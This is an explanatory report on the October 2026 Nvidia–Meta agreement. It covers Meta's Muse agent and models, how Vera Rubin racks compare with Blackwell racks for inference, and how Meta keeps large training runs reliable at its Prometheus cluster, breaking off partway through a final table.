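# Meta's Muse AI models and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the October 2026 agreement

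## What Nvidia and Meta announced, and what Muse is

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Muse can read a user's email, fill in forms on websites and buy things, within limits that the user sets. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. The agent depends on a family of AI models also called Muse. The agent and the models already run on equipment from Nvidia, the American company whose chips power much of the world's AI.

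On 26 October 2026 Nvidia and Meta announced that they would work together to improve how the Muse models train and run, and that Meta planned to install more Nvidia hardware, including Vera Rubin systems. Vera Rubin succeeds Nvidia's Blackwell generation and combines two kinds of chip. Rubin is a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which companies use to train and run AI models. Vera is a CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs, and Nvidia also puts it in servers without GPUs.

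Nearly everything public about the agreement comes from one short press release, *NVIDIA and Meta to Expand Collaboration on Muse*, which NVIDIA dated Monday 26 October. Some reports, including the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026), date the news to Tuesday. Because so little else is public, the release's exact wording matters more than it would in a contract with figures.

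### What the companies committed to

Nvidia and Meta used "will" for some parts of the plan, "intends" for others and "consider" for the rest. Reading all three as "will" makes the agreement seem much bigger than the one they announced.

| Part of the plan | Wording in the release | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-X networking and BlueField-4 processors | Meta "will also deploy" them | Commitment, with no quantity or date |
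| More Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs | Meta "intends to expand" their deployment | Intention |
| Joint optimization of Muse for performance and cost | The companies "intend to further deepen" their collaboration | Intention |
| OpenShell and Sentry | The companies "will also consider" working on them | Possibility |

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's networking equipment for AI data centres. It uses a variant of Ethernet, the technology that links ordinary office computers. BlueField-4 is a processor that takes over a server's network traffic. OpenShell is Nvidia software for deploying AI agents safely, and Sentry is a tool for monitoring what agents do. The companies have promised only to consider these last two products.

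The firmest verb in the October announcement applies to Spectrum-X, which Meta had already adopted across its infrastructure when it announced an earlier agreement with Nvidia in February (Meta, 2026). That agreement already included Vera Rubin clusters and joint work on models.

The release also varies in how firmly it words the commitments. In the opening bullet points, Meta is "to expand" its Vera Rubin and Vera CPU deployment, but in the body it "intends" to. In the opening sentence, the companies "will partner" to improve training and inference performance, but two sentences later they "intend" to do so through optimizations across workflows. It is safer to rely on the weaker wording, under which the companies firmly promise to work together and Meta plans to install more hardware, but neither company promises a particular result.

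Meta is still very likely to receive more Vera Rubin systems. Rob Thubron, in TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia*, puts the company's expected capital spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, nearly all of it for AI infrastructure. It is unclear how many more systems will arrive, when, and how much of their computing time will go to Muse.

Some of the press coverage went further than the companies did. The headline of Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta As Muse AI Moves To Vera Rubin*, suggests that Muse is leaving other hardware behind. But the article correctly reports that Muse models and agents already run on Nvidia infrastructure, and the companies consistently describe an expansion. They do not announce that Meta will retire its older machines, and Meta could run Muse on old and new Nvidia racks side by side for years, consistently with the release. The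 headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia’s new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, is closer to the release because it names the buyer without saying how Meta will use the chips.

The sentence about Vera Rubin does not mention Muse. Meta intends the new hardware "for next-generation AI agents", and Muse is the obvious candidate because it is Meta's main agent and the subject of the whole announcement. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some Vera Rubin systems will run Muse models, but this is an inference, and it does not show what share of them will.

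The release also gives no site or speed target. Meta and Nvidia want "maximum performance per watt" and a better total cost of ownership, the total a company pays to buy, house, power and maintain hardware over its working life. They give no starting value for either, so outsiders will be unable to tell later whether the joint work succeeded. The companies also credit Muse with "frontier-level benchmark performance" and "surging consumer downloads" but give no figures, as TechSpot pointed out.

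Nvidia will also invest $3 billion in Meta's share offering. Because Meta is one of Nvidia's large customers, TechSpot links the investment to a wider worry about circular financing, in which chip suppliers invest in their own customers.

### The agent and the models

Nvidia and Meta refer in the release to "Muse and the Muse family of models". Muse is the product people use, an agent that sends text to a Muse model and gets text back. Other companies' software can use several of the same models without the agent.

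Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that people message as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it requests approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Most functions are free, and people who want more can subscribe. Users can give their agent a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the project is called Hatch inside the company and that staff had been using it since early 2026.

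A model is a very large set of numbers and a recipe for turning an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by running the model on data or practice tasks and adjusting them a little each time. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change the numbers. Training is a large job that Meta does once for each version, while inference happens every time someone uses the agent, so its cost grows with the number of users. The companies promise to work on both training and inference.

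The first Muse model was Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on 8 April, presents it as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI division. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It accepts images as well as text and can operate other software. Meta said at the time that its rebuilt methods matched the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026). The figure is Meta's own, but it illustrates how better design can save computing on a scale that buyers usually look for in new chips.

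Meta then updated Spark three times in two months. It released version 1.1 on 9 July and claimed that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Version 1.2 followed in early August. Meta said it had trained this version much more on coding tasks, in a wider range of practice environments, and alongside Muse Code, its own coding agent, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. Training a model for agents therefore involves running a lot of software as well as feeding the model text. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said its improvements would be really helpful for personal agents (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*). Six days later Meta launched the agent, which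 used Spark, almost certainly version 1.3.

Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, has little to do with the agent in Meta's data centres. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download the model under a licence that lets people use and alter it freely. Hugging Face, whose website hosts many such open models, explains in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) that Meta made Glimmer to run on a user's own machine. Meta produced it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that the larger model was probably Spark, which is available only through Meta's API, a way for outside software to send requests to a model on Meta's servers. The difference matters for the Nvidia agreement because cheaper inference in Meta's data centres helps the models that Meta serves itself,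 but not copies of Glimmer on users' own computers.

On 12 October, two weeks before the agreement, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained them at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, and both build on larger base models than Spark 1.3 does. Meta said that Wonder would "soon" power parts of the Muse agent, for subscribers first, and that the company would later use it to develop specialized models for everyone on Muse. Larger models generally need more computation to produce the same amount of text, which may be why paying users come first. If so, cheaper inference could let Meta offer the better model to more people.

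The newest Muse model is Ember, which Meta released on 9 November, two weeks after the agreement. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists its intended uses as calling other software, doing parts of coding jobs, sorting requests, extracting facts from text and reading long documents. Agents repeat these tasks all day. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Ember scored 35.8 at an estimated cost of about 14 cents per task, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 36.2 at 41 cents. Ember's low cost is not evidence that the agreement is working, because two weeks is too short for the joint work to have shaped a finished model. The model does show that Meta has a second way to make agents cheaper, by giving simple steps to a smaller model.

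### One request, from the phone to the GPUs and back

Meta has published enough about how the agent is built to show how it handles a request. For example, a user might ask the Muse app to find flights and a hotel for four days in Lisbon in March for under $1,500.

The app connects directly to a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that is reserved for the user. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others but stays separate from them. Sheasha describes a Linux system with a browser, storage, and enough processing power and memory to compile code or handle several jobs at once. The user's files and the access rights to connected services, such as email, stay on this machine.

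The virtual machine runs the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent. The harness collects what the model will need. For the Lisbon trip, that might be the user's message, some general instructions, what Muse remembers about the user's taste in hotels, the relevant days from the calendar and a list of available tools. The harness and the browser it will open next are ordinary software, so they run on general-purpose processors and don't need a GPU.

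The large model runs outside the virtual machine, on servers with GPUs. Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the virtual machine for inference, and that a separate set of safety models and classifiers inspects both the request to the main model and its response.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word and which the model reads or writes as single units. A page of English is several hundred tokens. The model then processes the entire input in a stage called prefill. GPUs are best at parallel work, and they can process the input tokens in parallel because all of them are available from the start.

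The second stage is decode, in which the model writes its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the GPUs have to fetch the model's numbers from memory again but do comparatively little calculation with them. Decode speed therefore tends to be limited by memory, whereas prefill speed is limited by calculation. Operators try to compensate by decoding for many users at once.

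To write its 500th token, the model has to take account of the previous 499 and the whole input. Recomputing all of this for each token would be far too slow, so the GPUs store intermediate results for every token they have already handled. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers that the model keeps for each token at each of its layers. The cache saves a lot of calculation, but it takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

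The model's first output will probably be an instruction to the harness to open the browser and search for flights to Lisbon on certain dates. This instruction passes back through the classifiers to the virtual machine, and the harness carries it out. Anything sent to an airline's website must first pass Sentinel, which checks every exchange between the agent and the outside world. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine but separately from the agent, which cannot override it.

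When the airline's page loads, its text becomes new input for the model, which runs a second round of prefill and decode. A third round may follow for another airline, and then more for the hotels. Muse can also start subagents, which take on parts of a job, so one might look at hotels while another compares flights. Each subagent has its own exchanges with a model. Between exchanges, the user is waiting for websites to respond, and faster GPUs don't shorten that wait.

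Meta's price list for Ember gives a rough sense of the quantities. Meta charges outside developers $0.10 for a million input tokens and $0.50 for a million output tokens, so a token costs five times as much to write as to read, which fits the difference between prefill and decode. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the Lisbon search takes 20 calls to the model. The first has 10,000 tokens of input, the model writes 300 tokens each time, and every round adds 4,000 tokens of web page. If the model had to read the whole history again at each call, the input would add up as follows:

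20 × 10,000 + (1 + 2 + … + 19) × 4,300 = 1,017,000 tokens

The output would be only 6,000 tokens. At Ember's prices, the input would cost about ten cents and the output 0.3 cents. These amounts mean little, because the agent launched on a different model, Spark, and Meta's prices are not the same as its own costs. The proportion is more informative, because an agent that works through web pages reads so much more than it writes that input makes up most of the cost, even though each output token is more expensive.

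In the same example, if the system keeps the KV cache from one call to the next, the GPUs process only the new material, which is 10,000 tokens at the start and 4,000 in each of the 19 later rounds. This reduces the total from 1,017,000 tokens to 86,000, about a twelfth. But the system has to store the cache somewhere while the browser waits for a page to load, and GPU memory is scarce.

When the model has found a flight and a hotel that fit the budget, the harness sends the proposal to the user's phone. The virtual machine keeps working even if the user has closed the app. Muse does not pay until the user agrees. According to Meta's launch post, the payment can then go through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to hide the real card details. If the user accepts the flight but rejects the hotel, the model receives the refusal as a few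 more tokens of input, and the hotel search starts again.

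## How a Vera Rubin rack differs from the racks Muse uses now

Nvidia and Meta did not say in October which machines run Muse today. The most likely candidates are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks, from the Blackwell generation, though Meta may also use older equipment. The Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds them. All three use fast links to join 72 GPUs in one cabinet so they can work as one large machine. The systems Meta plans to add are probably Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, since Nvidia markets its four-GPU Vera Rubin system for scientific computing.

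### The parts of the rack

The Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon and room for eight stacks of memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The memory is HBM4, a kind of high-bandwidth memory whose chips are stacked right beside the processor, close enough to have thousands of connections to it. Nvidia's current specification page lists 288 GB per GPU, readable at 19.2 terabytes a second (TB/s). At that speed, a GPU could read its whole memory about 67 times a second. This memory holds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the KV caches of conversations in progress.

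Nvidia calls a unit of two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU a superchip. A diagram in WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* shows two superchips in each compute tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack. The rack's 72 GPUs fill 18 of these trays. Other trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, which gives each Rubin GPU 3 TB/s for exchanging data with the others.

Large models need these links because they are usually split across several GPUs, which have to swap partial results many times for every token. Many are also "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, notes that a GB200 rack can spread those experts over dozens of GPUs without using the slower network outside the rack. A Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs, but each link is faster.

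The Vera CPU runs the ordinary software that keeps the GPUs supplied with work. It has 88 cores and up to 1.5 TB of its own memory, which is slower than HBM4 but much larger. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) calculates that the rack has three times the CPU memory of a GB300 rack and twice the bandwidth between CPU and GPU, which should help with moving KV caches out of GPU memory.

That could be useful for Muse, whose model often has to wait for a website. Suppose the KV cache for the Lisbon search has grown to 5 GB. Nvidia lists 1.8 TB/s for the link between a Vera CPU and its GPUs. Even at half that speed, the cache could move to CPU memory or back in under six milliseconds, and other users could use the freed GPU memory while the model waits.

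CPU memory capacity is less certain than the other specifications. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes an unconfirmed plan to halve it to about 28 TB per rack to save money. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports that Nvidia's page now lists "up to" 1.5 TB per CPU instead of a flat 1.5 TB. The new wording would allow smaller configurations but doesn't confirm the plan.

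Liquid cools the entire compute tray. The water can enter the rack at 45°C, warmer than the outdoor air in most places on most days, so a data centre can often get rid of the heat without refrigeration. The trays have no fans or internal hoses, according to an essay by MANISH AI, and Wccftech reports that installation takes two hours instead of the previous two days. Lockwood writes in notes on the chip that Nvidia used the same frame for Blackwell. A data centre with Blackwell racks may therefore have the floor space for Vera Rubin, but it needs more power and cooling for each rack.

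### The three racks compared

The table uses Nvidia's current specification pages for Vera Rubin and its pages for the GB300 and GB200. Those pages don't give rack power, so the last row combines a manufacturer's datasheet with outside estimates. A petaflop (PFLOP) is a thousand trillion calculations, and FP4 means the chip calculates with numbers of about four bits.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
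|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 compute, dense | 720 PFLOPS | 1,080 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS |
| FP4 compute, sparse | 1,440 PFLOPS | 1,440 PFLOPS | 3,600 PFLOPS |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB | 20 TB | 20.7 TB |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Rack power (not from Nvidia) | about 120–140 kW | 132–140 kW | about 180–230 kW |

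The sparse figures assume that some of a model's weights are zero in a pattern that lets the chip skip part of the work. Few models have that pattern unless a developer has pruned them to fit, so the dense figures are safer to rely on. Nvidia labels Vera Rubin's sparse figure "inference" and its dense figure "training", so it is easy to compare a sparse figure with a dense one by mistake. At the January launch, the company promised five times the inference performance of the GB200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. That ratio matches Rubin's 50 sparse petaflops per GPU divided by the GB200's 10 dense petaflops. Per GPU, Rubin has 3.5 times the GB200's dense compute and 2.5 times its sparse compute.

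Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth per Rubin GPU in 2025, then raised the figure to 20.5 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, and later to 22 TB/s. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that memory suppliers were struggling to meet the 22 TB/s target and expected the first deliveries to be closer to 20 TB/s. The final figure is 19.2 TB/s. Nvidia also cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU but did not change the headline compute figures, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026).

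HardverFokusz.hu reported the lower numbers on 26 October, the day of the Meta agreement. A few days later, Nvidia said that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and that the lower ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Many articles still give the old figures, and some of the oldest also call the rack NVL144, a name Nvidia has since dropped.

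The power figures are the least certain in the table. The GB300 range comes from the datasheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026). The GB200 range comes only from a Korean blog post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, which gives one range for both Blackwell racks. The server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per Vera Rubin rack in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Other articles give 190 kW for a lower power setting and 230 kW for a higher one, but both numbers come from a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, as Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide* notes.

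Power use can be estimated from Nvidia's page, which describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for every 72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives an unofficial maximum of 2.3 kW for the GPU alone. If that is right, GPUs running at their maximum would leave only 0.2 kW each for processors, networking and cooling, so the design presumably keeps them below it.

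On these estimates, a Vera Rubin rack has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 rack but draws 1.3 to 1.7 times as much power, so its bandwidth per kilowatt is only about 1.4 to 1.9 times as high. Bandwidth per kilowatt may be the more useful comparison for Meta, since the agreement's stated aim is performance per watt and a data centre can run out of power before it runs out of floor space. Nvidia also advertises a tenth of the GB200's cost per token, a larger improvement than any row of the table shows. Much of that improvement would have to come from software, how the operator runs the rack, or the choice of test.

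### What NVFP4 does

NVFP4 is Nvidia's format for storing a model's numbers in about four bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 patterns, which NVFP4 uses for the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A model's weights are usually much smaller than the nonzero values in this list and vary widely, so the format puts them in blocks of 16 and stores a shared scale factor for each block.

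Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.030. The scale factor is then 0.005, because 6 × 0.005 = 0.030. Another weight in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2 when divided by 0.005. The format has no 2.2, so the weight is stored as 2, which the chip reads back as 0.010. Using so few bits causes rounding errors like this one, so developers have to test whether the model still answers well. The scale factor takes eight bits per block, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. A further scale factor, shared by a whole table of weights, adds almost nothing to that average.

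Smaller weights leave more memory free for KV caches and take less time to read. They also let the GPU do more calculations at once, because circuits for shorter numbers are smaller. A Rubin GPU can do 35 petaflops in NVFP4 without sparsity, compared with 17.5 in eight-bit formats and 4 in 16-bit formats.

The Blackwell racks also support NVFP4, so the format isn't in itself a reason to replace them. The gain from Rubin depends heavily on the number format. A Rubin GPU has 3.5 times the dense compute of a GB300 GPU in eight bits and 2.3 times in four bits, but only 1.6 times in 16 bits. It isn't clear from the October announcement which format Meta uses for the Muse models. NVFP4 is also proprietary, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* notes, so Meta might have to convert an NVFP4 model before running it on another company's chips.

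### Why prefill and decode gain by different amounts

Calculation speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. This is because a GPU uses each weight it fetches for thousands of input tokens in prefill, but for only one token when decoding for a single user. For each token, the GPU does roughly two operations with the weight, a multiplication and an addition.

The specifications give a rough crossover point. A Rubin GPU can do 35,000 trillion dense operations a second and read 19.2 trillion bytes, or about 1,820 operations for every byte. An NVFP4 weight takes up 0.5625 bytes and needs two operations per token, so the two limits meet when the GPU handles this many tokens at once:

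1,820 × 0.5625 ÷ 2 ≈ 510 tokens

With fewer tokens, memory speed is the limit, and with more, the speed of the calculating circuits is. The crossover is about 350 tokens on the GB200 and 530 on the GB300. A web page of 4,000 tokens is far above all three crossovers, and a single user's decode, at one token, is far below them. The estimate leaves out the KV cache and the work of comparing tokens with one another, both of which grow with the length of the conversation.

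If Muse runs on GB200 racks today, moving to Vera Rubin would multiply the prefill limit by 3.5 and the decode limit by 2.4. If it runs on GB300 racks, the gains would be almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.4 times, because the GB300 has more FP4 compute than the GB200 but the same bandwidth. The gains from GB300 are this close only in NVFP4. For a model in an eight-bit format, the prefill limit would be 3.5 times that of either rack.

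Nvidia has also designed a chip for each of the two kinds of work. Rubin CPX, intended for reading long inputs, has cheaper memory with a bandwidth of only 2 TB/s, according to *Another Giant Leap*. According to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, the Groq 3 chip has only about 500 MB of memory but can read it at about 80 TB/s, which suits decode. Meta has not named either chip among the products it will deploy under the October agreement.

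### An example with an invented model

Muse Wonder's size does not appear to be public, so this example uses an invented model that reads 50 GB of weights for each token, or about 89 billion weights in NVFP4. For simplicity, it assumes that the whole model fits on one GPU and that the GPU always reaches its listed speed, although real systems are slower.

With one user, the bandwidth divided by 50 GB gives the highest possible decode speed. The two Blackwell GPUs each read 8 TB/s, which allows 160 tokens a second. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s allows 384. The earlier target of 22 TB/s would have allowed 440, so Nvidia's revision lowers the maximum by about an eighth.

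In each later round of the Lisbon search, the model reads a 4,000-token web page and writes 300 tokens. Reading the page takes at least 71 milliseconds on a GB200 GPU, 47 on a GB300 GPU and 20 on a Rubin GPU. Writing the 300 tokens takes 1.9 seconds on either Blackwell GPU and 0.8 on Rubin. For a single user, writing output takes almost all of the time, even though input makes up most of the bill at Meta's list prices. Over all 20 rounds, the writing time falls from about 38 seconds on Blackwell to 16 on Rubin.

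Most operators share each GPU among many users through batching, in which the GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. Reading the weights therefore takes no longer for 40 users than for one, but each user has a separate KV cache, which the GPU must also read. The table shows the decode limits when every user is near the end of a long search and has a 5 GB cache, with some memory left free.

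| Invented example, one GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Data read per step | 175 GB | 250 GB | 250 GB |
| Tokens a second per user | 46 | 32 | 77 |
| Tokens a second in total | about 1,140 | 1,280 | about 3,070 |

On Rubin, going from one user to 40 raises total output eightfold, from 384 tokens a second to about 3,070, but cuts each user's speed to 77. In short conversations, with caches of 0.1 GB, the same 40 users would get about 356 tokens a second each, or 14,200 in total. Agent work often involves long histories, so batching probably saves less for Muse than for a chatbot that answers brief questions.

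Nvidia says the GB300's larger memory allows larger batches and higher throughput. In the example, the GB300 serves 15 more users than the GB200, but its total output is only 12% higher because the memory bandwidth is the same, and each user gets slower answers. Rubin has as much memory as the GB300 and reads it 2.4 times as fast, so Meta could give the same number of users faster answers, but it could not fit many more users on each GPU unless it moved some caches elsewhere.

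Meta would probably split a large model across several GPUs, which can read their shares at the same time. Four Rubin GPUs would read 12.5 GB each per token and could in theory write about 1,540 tokens a second for one user. They would lose some of that speed exchanging results over NVLink, which has improved by only 1.7 times since Blackwell, so decoding may speed up by less than 2.4 times for a model spread over many GPUs. With a mixture-of-experts model, the GPUs also have to read more weights at each step when the batch is large, because its users need different experts.

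### Whether Vera Rubin was shipping by late 2026

Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin in volume by late 2026. In August, Nvidia's product page described the rack as in full production. According to TecStudio, Nvidia confirmed in late October that customers had been receiving racks since the previous week. On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that the NVL72 had shipped and that Vera Rubin was off to an "explosive start".

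Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is a lot for a product whose racks had only just begun to reach customers. The total may be this high because Nvidia counts much of the revenue when it delivers chips and boards to server makers, before anyone assembles and installs the racks. If so, the $20 billion is a better measure of how many parts Nvidia had sold than of how many racks were running.

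It is less clear how many of the early racks went to Meta. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reported in mid-November that the first racks were reaching the largest data-centre operators. It named Oracle, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, but not Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta was still waiting, because the four named companies rent computing power to others and have reason to advertise new hardware early, whereas Meta mostly buys hardware for its own use.

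## Training Muse models at Prometheus and adding Vera Rubin racks

Meta trained the Muse models at Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), published by four Meta engineers a week before the agreement with Nvidia, describes the site and gives figures for how reliably it trained Muse Wonder. The figures are Meta's own, but they show what Vera Rubin has to improve on.

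Two years ago the Prometheus site ran ordinary web traffic. It now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million. According to *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026), Meta has also added space quickly by putting servers in tents that take three months to build. A network layer that Meta (2026) described in February connects GPUs in different buildings so they can work on the same job.

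Meta has finished the first phase of Prometheus and used it to train the Muse models. The cluster has both GB200 and GB300 racks. Catalina, Meta's version of the GB200 system, splits the 72 GPUs evenly between two racks instead of putting them all in one, but fast links still connect all 72. Each GPU also has its own CPU, while Nvidia's standard design has one CPU for every two GPUs. Lee and colleagues write that the cluster's capacity makes larger models and longer inputs practical. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder can take in a million tokens at once.

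### Why one slow server can hold up a training run

Muse Wonder went through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, it attempts practice tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Meta says these models trained on varied, long-running tasks.

A large pretraining job runs in steps. At each step, groups of GPUs process different examples and calculate how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results and update the weights. No group can start the next step early, because the update depends on the results from all of them.

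If 8,000 GPUs normally take ten seconds for a step and a fault makes one server take eleven, all the other GPUs wait a second at every step. The job uses 192,000 GPU-hours a day (one GPU running for an hour is one GPU-hour), and the slow server wastes an eleventh of them, or about 17,500. Meta warned in an earlier post about its training clusters that "bad hosts are very bad", where a host is a server (Meta, 2024).

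Slow servers can also be harder to find than failed ones, because the job keeps running. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to exchange data, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

A server that fails outright usually stops a training job. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, it reloads the latest checkpoint on working servers and repeats any work done since it was saved. Some failures don't produce an error message. While another developer was training its model, failed network cards left jobs hanging because a bug in Nvidia's communication software kept the errors from reaching the training program (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

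The risk grows with the number of parts. *MCCL* gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs in which each link between a network card and a switch lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with one link per GPU, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes:

43,800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours

### How Meta keeps a run going

According to summaries of Meta's article, the company trains on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each linked group and keeps eight spare. If a working GPU fails, a spare in the same group can replace it and use the same fast links, while one from outside the group would have to use the slower network. Using 64 may also be convenient because it can be halved repeatedly, which makes it easy to split a model into equal parts.

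Suppose, for illustration, that one GPU in 100 is out of service at any moment and that failures are independent. The chance that all 72 GPUs in a group are working is then 0.99 to the power of 72, or about 48%, while the chance that at least 64 are working is well over 99.99%. Treating eight GPUs as spares could therefore let a job use almost every group instead of fewer than half. Real failures are less independent, because a broken server takes out all its GPUs at once.

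The drawback is that a ninth of the GPUs are idle unless Meta finds other work for them. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* also recommends using fewer of a rack's servers for each job to make the job more reliable. SkyPilot offers software for arranging jobs this way, so it has an interest in the advice, but Meta seems to have reached the same conclusion.

When spares aren't enough, Meta reportedly removes only the affected copy of the model. A large job trains many identical copies at once, each on different examples. If each copy needs five groups of 64 GPUs, or 320 in all, a job with 8,000 GPUs has 25 copies. Removing one leaves 96% of the GPUs running, whereas a full restart would stop all of them. The next updates use slightly fewer examples, which should do little harm for a short time. Once the missing copy has working GPUs again, it can load the current weights from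 one of the others.

These two methods limit the damage from a fault but don't prevent it. Meta and Nvidia have also reportedly worked together to find the causes of link and memory faults. Meta would find it hard to solve the link problems alone. Communication software can't easily resend data after an NVLink failure, because NVLink doesn't report which transfers finished or keep the information needed to repeat them. For this reason, *R2CC* (2025), which proposes a way to recover from network failures during training, excludes NVLink failures and says that handling them would require redesigning how the links transfer data.

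Some fixes arrive as firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Meta can reportedly install an update across its machines within hours. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, an engineer's article about large clusters, describes a slower rollout (Vashishtha, 2026). It stopped automatically after six days because too many servers had restarted badly. Those servers had already been stuck for hours, so the update wasn't at fault. Vashishtha's team corrected the health check and finished the rollout nine days later. During a rollout, some servers still have the old fault, and engineers have to trace problems on a cluster running two firmware versions.

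### What Meta achieved with Muse Wonder

Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time or capacity that goes into useful training progress, but companies don't all measure it the same way. Lockwood, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, notes that an earlier Meta paper used the word for the overall use of a cluster and acknowledged that this differs from the usual definition. These differences make Meta's results hard to compare with those of other companies.

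The goodput percentages may exclude the spare GPUs. If Meta measures goodput only on the 64 working GPUs in each group of 72, then 85% goodput in pretraining means that about 76% of the GPU time it has paid for goes into training progress (64 ÷ 72 × 85%). The equivalent for reinforcement learning is 80%.

Reinforcement learning may score higher because less of the work has to be synchronized. Many GPUs generate attempts at tasks, and if one fails, the system can often give its task to another. The Beam developers recorded 99 failures in a large reinforcement learning job and resolved 89 of them automatically, but a failure in the part that updates the weights still required restarting the whole job.

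Meta also reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for the Muse Wonder runs. A single GPU would need more than five years to run for that long. A job with 8,000 GPUs gets through 192,000 GPU-hours in a day, which gives about four interruptions:

192,000 ÷ 47,000 = 4.1

Meta has since raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, partly through firmware fixes. The table converts this and other figures to the same group of 8,000 GPUs. The mid-2025 and target figures come from summaries of Meta's article.

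| | GPU-hours between interruptions | Interruptions a day on 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, on H100 GPUs | about 51,000 | 3.8 |
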